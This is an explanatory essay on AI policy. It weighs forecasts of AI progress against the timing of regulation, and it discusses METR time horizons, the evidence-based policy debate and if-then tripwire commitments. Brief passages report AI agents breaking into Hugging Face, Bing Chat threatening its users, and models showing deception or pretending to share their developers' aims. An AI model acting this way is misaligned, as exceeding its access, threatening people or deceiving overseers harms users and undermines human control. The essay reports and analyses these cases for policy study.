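If forecasts of AI progress fail, forecasts of danger may fail too. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as with self-driving cars. An article in City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, attacked *AI 2027* and warned against regulating based on speculative projections. But the article also claimed that AI progress was slowing, which later measurements contradict. A forecast of slow progress can mislead a government as easily as a forecast of fast progress.

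The usual answer is that being late costs more than being early. Suppose every year of having safeguards ready before anyone needs them costs *E*, and every year of needing them before they are ready costs *L*. Moving the deadline slightly earlier wastes *E* if the danger arrives after it and saves *L* if the danger arrives before it. The best deadline is the date by which the danger has a probability of

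*p* = *E* / (*E* + *L*)

If being late is as bad as being early, *p* is 50%, so governments should aim for the median date. If being late is nine times as bad, *p* is 10%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. If we treat that milestone as the start of the danger, which is crude, the deadline is 2047 in the first case and 2027 in the second.

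This reasoning requires only that forecasters be uncertain, not that they be biased towards slow progress, so it holds even though they sometimes overestimate progress. Past surprises can show that forecasters' ranges are too narrow, in which case the true 10% date is earlier than the stated one. The Hypermind crowd of 2021 seems to have had this problem, but AI Digest's respondents didn't.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the sizes of *L* and *E*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the main reason for thinking that *L* is huge: nobody can learn from a catastrophe that humanity doesn't recover from. But a safeguard prevents *L* only if it works, and *E*, the cost of acting early, may be large as well. City Journal cites an economist's estimate that complying with existing AI rules costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. That range is so wide that the cost of acting early is almost as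 uncertain as the date of the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about the threat to liberty. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, which suggests that governments can reverse some premature rules. But Narayanan and Kapoor fear that if each powerful new technology brings new controls, the expansion of government power will become permanent.

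People also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and generalist forecasters with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth up to 20% of the loss by the first estimate and 0.12% by the second. Even 0.12% of a loss that large would pay for a lot of testing and monitoring, so the two groups could agree on cheap measures and still disagree about a long pause.

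Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, object to using such probability estimates at all, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because the virus might not spread as well outside China.

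The group admits that critics could point to false alarms instead, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. One example on each side is weak evidence either way. But a government that ignores a risk because nobody can measure it is in practice treating the probability as zero, which has no better basis than other estimates.

### A rule that takes 36 months

To see how much AI could change while lawmakers work, we can extend METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, over 36 months:

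| Doubling time | Growth in 36 months | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 35 times | 35 hours, nearly a working week |
| 4 months | 512 times | 512 hours, about 13 working weeks |

If the doubling time were four months, lawmakers would have to finish within about 21 months to see no more than 35-fold growth. The assumption of 36 months is not extreme, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 52 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

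The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant for three years, though it has already changed. It treats METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, as a fair sample of whatever the rule covers. It also assumes nobody revises the rule in the meantime, but the EU's legislators added new duties to theirs.

A model with a horizon 512 times as long isn't 512 times as dangerous. Suppose a certain cyberattack takes a skilled person 40 hours. If we use METR's curve with *β* at 0.86, as in the earlier example, the model's chance of carrying out the attack is:

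| Horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% |
| 35 hours | 47% |
| 512 hours | 90% |

The last step makes the horizon almost 15 times as long but less than doubles the chance of success. The damage also depends on whether attackers can get the model and whether the target has already used a similar model to fix its weaknesses. Some harms, such as fake sexual images, don't need a long horizon.

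The drawback of starting earlier is that lawmakers know less. The Commission's 2021 draft was a poor fit for language models, and a 2019 draft would probably have been worse. Governments can sometimes respond effectively after an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that led to new curbs on trading, including automatic halts. Waiting works only if the first accident is small enough to recover from.

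*Radical Optionality* avoids this problem by proposing that governments build their capacity to act before anyone knows exactly what they will have to do. It assumes that there is a real possibility of AI bringing a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that people are deeply uncertain about the details, and that some government oversight is inevitable. These assumptions can hold even if nobody was surprised by recent progress.

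Laws also miss things for reasons other than the speed of progress. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the EU's duty to report serious incidents, which had applied for less than a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It proposes that regulators interpret the Act according to its purpose, so that similar incidents are reported. They can do that without waiting years for a new law.

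### Experts who changed their minds

Researchers cited for having become more worried about AI are a selected sample. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 60 become more worried and 60 become less worried. If journalists interview ten from the first group, their readers learn of ten changes of mind, all in the same direction, although average opinion in the field hasn't changed. To judge the argument, we would also need to hear from the people who became less worried and the 880 whose views didn't change.

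The AI Impacts surveys do include such people, and the date by which they give machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task is still 18 years earlier than in the 2022 round. The converts therefore weren't unusual in expecting human-level AI sooner than before. However, few of the invited researchers replied, and an earlier date for human-level AI doesn't necessarily mean greater danger.

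An expert's change of mind may also add little to the evidence everyone already has. Yoshua Bengio changed his mind because of systems such as ChatGPT, which anyone can examine. His opinion is still some evidence, since he may understand the results better than most people, but we shouldn't count ChatGPT once as evidence and then again for every expert it impressed. Employees who have seen unreleased models can add more, but they also have the most money at stake.

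### Do better forecasters worry more?

In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about existential risk than the others. Their track records therefore give little help in deciding whom to trust when experts disagree about that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with their estimates of several long-term risks, such as catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

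It is hard to settle the argument by track record, because neither the superforecasters' poor results on AI nor their good general records show whether they were right to expect little danger.

However, only four of the 38 resolved questions concerned AI performance, so the accuracy scores mostly reflect forecasts about other subjects. Luck also affects short-range scores and could hide a weak relationship. We can't conclude that people who foresaw AI's progress are no better at judging its risks, because the institute's comparison didn't test that directly.

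One of the questions that will resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, that would be 6.6 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts, but it would again concern what AI can do, not how dangerous it is.

### How much evidence should come before rules?

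If neither trends nor experts can settle how dangerous AI is, governments have to decide how much evidence to wait for. This question became prominent in 2024 during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that rules should be "rooted in science and fact". Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy at the time doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

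In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal" rules should require a high standard of evidence of risk, because otherwise they might do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to existing technology. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would, its marginal risk is low, even if the answer looks alarming.

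Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing, because companies hold much of it. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, released in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

Casper and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen about 39% of the time.

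They propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them keep records and report accidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since those produce evidence.

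They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

Complying with process rules takes time. Casper and colleagues call the downside of accidentally making a company register a model "practically negligible", but City Journal cites an estimate that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, more than half a year's work for one full-time employee. That could be a burden for a start-up, though it would hardly matter to a company spending $100 million on a training run. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers by setting a threshold for computing power, but Bommasani and colleagues say there is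 no solid evidence for the thresholds in use.

Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 paper had industry ties it didn't list, and they compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Undeclared interests are a good reason to read the paper carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. It also calls for more transparency from developers and an early warning system for dangerous abilities.

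The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want more information from companies and accept that costly restrictions need a stronger justification than paperwork does. They disagree about how long governments can safely wait if the evidence remains unclear.

### Rules triggered by a measurement

A government can also write a rule now that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain level of ability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes this approach. A company or regulator first identifies a "tripwire capability", such as the ability to spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. If a model has it, the developer must add safeguards, for example better protection against theft of the model. Developers of models without it avoid the expense. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire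 Capabilities for AI*, which Karnofsky published three months later, proposes six abilities that might serve as tripwires.

People can adopt a rule like this without agreeing on a date. Suppose Ana expects a dangerous ability in 2028 and Ben expects it in 2050. The rule requires little beyond regular testing for decades if Ben is right, and the safeguards apply in 2028 if Ana is. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar plan, matching possible events to policy responses, because people who disagree about the future may still agree on how to respond to a particular event.

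The speed of progress still matters under a rule with no fixed date, because safeguards take time to install. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours, and that the safeguards take a year to put in place. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in that year, so officials should start work on the safeguards when it reaches about 12 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold, and they should start at 5 hours. If they wait until 12 hours, expecting the seven-month rate, and progress then speeds up to the four-month rate, the model will become dangerous about five months before the safeguards are ready.

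Someone also has to measure the ability in time, which is hard when abilities can go unnoticed or appear abruptly. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, has discussed how companies can use such thresholds to decide when to tighten security. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter also considers that the state might have to step in at a critical moment.

The hardest part may be getting people to follow the rule once a model triggers it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers a commitment someone might have made in 2020, to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. But nobody made that commitment in 2020, and a person choosing triggers in hindsight can pick ones that AI has already met. A company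 could also argue that its model hadn't met a trigger as vague as "deceptive behaviour". A rule would be harder to evade if it specified the test and the score in advance, and if someone other than the developer ran the test.
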